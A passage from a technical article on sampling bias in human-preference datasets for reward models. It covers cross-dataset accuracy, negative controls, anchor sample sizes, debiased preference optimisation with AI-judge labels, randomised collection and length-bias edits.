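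| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF, helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because some test sets are harder than others. On HH-RLHF's helpful pairs, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.6 points below the one trained on HH-RLHF itself. Across all the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets tested and two model families, the average drop from training on another dataset was 5.2 points. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork's earlier pool, and likewise reports that in most cases the model trained on the same dataset as the test did best.

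Le, Cao and colleagues caution that the losses have no single cause, because the datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 389 in HelpSteer3, and the datasets also differ in size.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) removes some of these differences. It trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs that a single Skywork reward model had relabelled. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback, 78.4% on SHP, 74.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% on HH-RLHF. Because the test labels came from a reward model, these results provide little evidence about differences between groups of people.

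The paper also proposes a measure of how well a dataset covers the comparisons that matter, called connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{E_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{target}}(f-g)}.$$

$f$ and $g$ are any two candidate reward functions, $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two responses in a pair, and the variance is taken among target responses to the same prompt. If $\lambda$ is near zero, at least two reward functions differ on the target responses but look almost the same in training. SHP's connectivity to the UltraFeedback test was about five times that of HH-RLHF. Connectivity can therefore help explain a poor result on a held-out source, and it needs no preference labels, but it can't detect unusual raters.

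Accuracy can hide the differences between sources in the running example. Reward models trained on source A and source B both predict that the detailed answer wins, so both get 58% of B's labels right. The average loss is more sensitive. On source B, it is 0.71 for the model trained on A and 0.68 for the model trained on B, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. Holding out a source still can't reveal an excess of experts that is the same in every source.

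### Negative controls

The answer to some comparisons should not depend on the source, such as when raters choose between a correct and an incorrect sum, or see the same two responses again in the opposite order. If one source's raters choose the wrong sum much more often than another's, the cause is more likely to be carelessness or a processing error than a difference in taste.

AI judges often fail the second kind of control. Jha showed three judges MultiPref pairs in both orders, and they reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. When only the output format changed, from a small structured record to a bare answer, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 items. Such controls can also reveal a filter that favours one side, provided they go through that filter along with the other comparisons.

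Passing these tests does not measure whether the pool represents people's tastes, because the developer chose questions on which tastes should not matter. Experts and lay people would all pick the correct sum, but the pool would still give a wrong estimate of how strongly people prefer the detailed answer.

### How many random comparisons does it take?

Every test so far compares the sources with one another or with an answer known in advance. To detect an error that all the sources share, the developer needs people drawn at random from the target population. For an 80% chance of detecting the running example's 16-point error at the usual 5% significance level, the number of random comparisons is about

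$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.16^2} \approx 77.$$

Allowing for sampling error in the pool's own 1,000 comparisons raises this to about 83.

The calculation assumes a different person for each comparison. If each person judged ten similar pairs, the developer could by chance draw more or fewer experts than expected, so it would need about 160 comparisons from 16 people. The sample is also random only if most of the people invited take part.

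Eighty-three comparisons would show that the pool is wrong, but not whether the true gap is positive or negative, because distinguishing 48% from an even split takes the 2,400 or so mentioned earlier. Smaller errors also take more comparisons to find, and an 8-point error requires more than 400. The result covers only one kind of comparison, so checking 20 topics separately would take 20 such samples.

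### A small anchor for a large biased dataset

A sample too small to train a reward model can still correct a larger dataset. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, develop two methods for combining many labels from an AI judge with a few from people. Let $L$ be a person's label, $\hat L$ the AI judge's label for the same pair, and $\ell$ the DPO loss. Their debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO) minimises

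$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\hat L_j)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell(\hat L_i)-\ell(L_i)\big].$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on the $N$ pairs that only the judge labelled. The second uses the $n$ anchor pairs, which have both labels, to estimate how much the judge's errors distort that loss. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for the two datasets containing responses from different language models. If the judge picks the detailed answer 64% of the time and people pick it 48% of the time, subtracting the second sum removes the 16-point error on average.

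DDPO assumes that the true reward is one the model can represent, that the weights have limits, and that the human labels are right for the target population. Up to a constant, its bound on the lost reward is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert,$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the language model, $\nu$ is how often the judge and people disagree, and the last factor is the error in the weights. If they disagree 10% of the time, the human labels count in this bound as if there were ten times as many.

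But $\nu$ cannot be small when people are divided. If a judge has no information about who is being asked, any detailed answer it gives will differ from that of at least 48% of people. The savings are therefore largest where nearly everyone agrees, which is also where the mix of raters matters least.

The bound also shows that errors in the weights can remain even with unlimited data. The second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), multiplies these errors by the judge's errors, as the doubly robust methods do. It has the judge estimate how often a new language model's responses would beat those of a reference model, then subtracts the judge's weighted average error on the anchor pairs. DIPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it reaches the lowest possible variance if the AI-labelled data are much more plentiful and the estimated preferences approach people's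 true ones. But the developer has to generate and judge new responses throughout training.

In most of the tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset at random to imitate a biased judge, then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In a harder test, they used a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The table shows win rates against the starting model for movie reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks. Where there were two sampling temperatures, the win rates are for the lower one.

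| Task | Biased labels | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Smaller model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

When labels were flipped at random, DDPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on correct ones. With the smaller model as judge, it closed 60%.

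Random flips are much easier to correct than selection. If people prefer a response with probability $p$ and 40% of labels are flipped at random, the observed preference rate is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. An 80% preference becomes 56%, so flipping shrinks the reward gap but doesn't change its sign. Having too many experts turned 48% into 64%, and random flipping at any rate below one half could not do that. The last row is closer to selection because a smaller model can repeat the same mistakes.

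The DDPO tests also lack a model trained only on the correctly labelled 20%, so we can't tell from them how much the biased labels contributed. The DIPO results suggest that this matters. On summaries, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, against 66.2% for its uncorrected counterpart and 85.3% with all the correct labels. A variant that gave the human labels extra weight won 77.6%. Pham and colleagues, working on image generators, found that their correction improved on naive training the most when the synthetic labels were furthest from human preferences.

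### When the biased labels come from people

An AI judge can label new anchor pairs on request, but the people who labeled an old preference dataset usually cannot be reached. A developer can instead draw the anchor pairs from the pool and have a random sample of the target population judge them again. Each anchor pair then has a label from the original annotators and one from the target population, as DDPO requires. This corrects for bias in who judged the pairs, but the developer still learns nothing about pairs that curators had already removed.

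Alternatively, the developer can train a model on the pool and use it as the biased judge. The anchor can then include new prompts and responses. The developer must keep the anchor pairs out of the model's training data, for the same reason that doubly robust methods need cross-fitting.

The developer would also have to add prompt weights, because DDPO's weights account for differences in responses but not in prompts. A pool has several biases instead of one. If Reddit users like jokes and paid raters do not, each source needs its own anchor pairs, or at least its own correction for the features on which the sources disagree.

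Old labels can make the estimate worse. Suppose 100 random people judge the two answers in the running example. Their choices alone estimate the correct share with a standard error of 5.0 points. If we instead start from the pool's 64% and subtract the difference between old and new labels on those 100 comparisons, the standard error rises to 7.1 points, because the old raters' choices add their own noise and don't help predict what these 100 people will choose.

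The pool becomes useful when there are many different pairs and the old labels help predict which responses new people will like. If old and new labels correlate at $\rho$ across pairs, the pool is very large and the developer weights the old labels optimally, then $n$ anchor comparisons are as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ would be without the pool. The 68% agreement when people judged the same pairs twice corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, so 100 comparisons would be only as informative as 115. The averaged verdicts of many raters, or a good reward model's predictions, should help more.

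A more modest approach keeps the reward learned from the pool and uses the anchor only to estimate a few adjustments to it, such as for detail or length. In the running example, the adjustment for detail is −0.66. A few hundred random comparisons could be enough to estimate several such adjustments, but not to train a reward model from scratch.

Checking or anchoring a correction this way relies on the anchor representing the target population. An AI judge is a doubtful substitute for the anchor because it may resemble one group of people more than another. Jha found that all three AI judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more often than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

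### Randomising while the data come in

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. The population must be representative because random allocation does not change who rates. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that in Community Alignment, as in PRISM, the people who label the responses also wrote the prompts. A follow-up could keep those natural prompts and also send each one to several randomly chosen people.

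Raters need not all have the same chance of being assigned a question. A developer may want experts to see most of the niche medical questions because experts' judgments of accuracy are more useful. If the system sends such a question to an expert with probability 0.9 and to a lay person with probability 0.1, it should store both probabilities with the label so that the weights are known instead of estimated. The rare lay judgments would still need large weights, but raising the lay probability to 0.3 would limit those weights.

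The same record should include each person's chance of being invited, the models that could have written each response, the order in which the responses appeared on screen, and any comparisons that people skipped. If a filter keeps a random share of the labels it would otherwise reject, the record should include that share too.

These records do not show how likely an invited person is to respond. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters for their reasons, which could reveal an objective that nobody thought to record. Such reasons contain some usable information. Movva and colleagues compared raters' explanations with the features their method had found in the same pairs, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature. When the comparison used randomly chosen features that were absent from the pairs, 33% did.

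### Editing one feature at a time

Random allocation does not separate features that nearly always occur together, such as completeness and length, so someone has to write responses with the missing combinations. Suppose people prefer a long answer A to a short answer B 64% of the time. An editor then trims A to the length of B without removing any content, and people prefer the trimmed version to B 45% of the time. The difference between the two reward gaps, $0.58 - (-0.20) = 0.78$, is how much people valued the extra length.

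Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, applied this idea to a pool of 699,000 comparisons from seven sources. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini edit them, changing either the length or the content while keeping the other fixed. A classifier checked whether the length edits had preserved the meaning.

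A reward model then scored the original and edited pairs. For 47% of the sampled pairs, more than half of the edits that changed only length reversed which response scored higher. That figure doesn't apply to the whole pool, since the sample contained only pairs where the longer response had won. It also reflects the reward model's scores, not human judgments.

For these pairs, Kim and colleagues trained reward models to prefer the response that won once the lengths matched. They also trained them to prefer an original response to one of the same length with worse content. On Chatbot Arena comparisons where people had chosen a much shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark went from 48.6% to 50.6%. Random guessing would score 50% on both. The reward model had stopped favouring long responses, but scores this close to chance aren't evidence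 that it could recognise better content.

Results were more encouraging for the language model trained with the corrected reward model. Its responses were just over half as long as those of the model trained with the original reward model, and they beat a reference model's responses 32.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the original. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%.

The main weakness is that people never judged the edited pairs. The labels are based on the assumption that length has no value of its own, but some readers may want the repetition or examples that an editor would cut. Showing a random sample of the edited pairs to people from the target population would test that assumption. They would have to come from that population because a panel that is 60% expert would only measure how much that panel likes length.

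### What better sampling is worth

Ten random comparisons have a typical error of about 16 points. The uncorrected pool in the running example has the same error, however large it grows. If the pool had recorded who was an expert, weighting would make its 1,000 comparisons as informative as 600 random ones. Adding that one field at collection is far cheaper than finding 600 random people later.

When a pool lacks such records, random sampling is most worthwhile for questions of taste on which the sources disagree or the sensitivity range includes zero. It is a poor use of money for checking arithmetic or medical facts, which requires competent raters more than representative ones. Replacing a whole pool would also be wasteful when a few hundred comparisons could correct its main biases. However, an anchor can correct only the differences that someone thought to test, so developers who are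 still collecting data should randomise what they can and record the probabilities they used.
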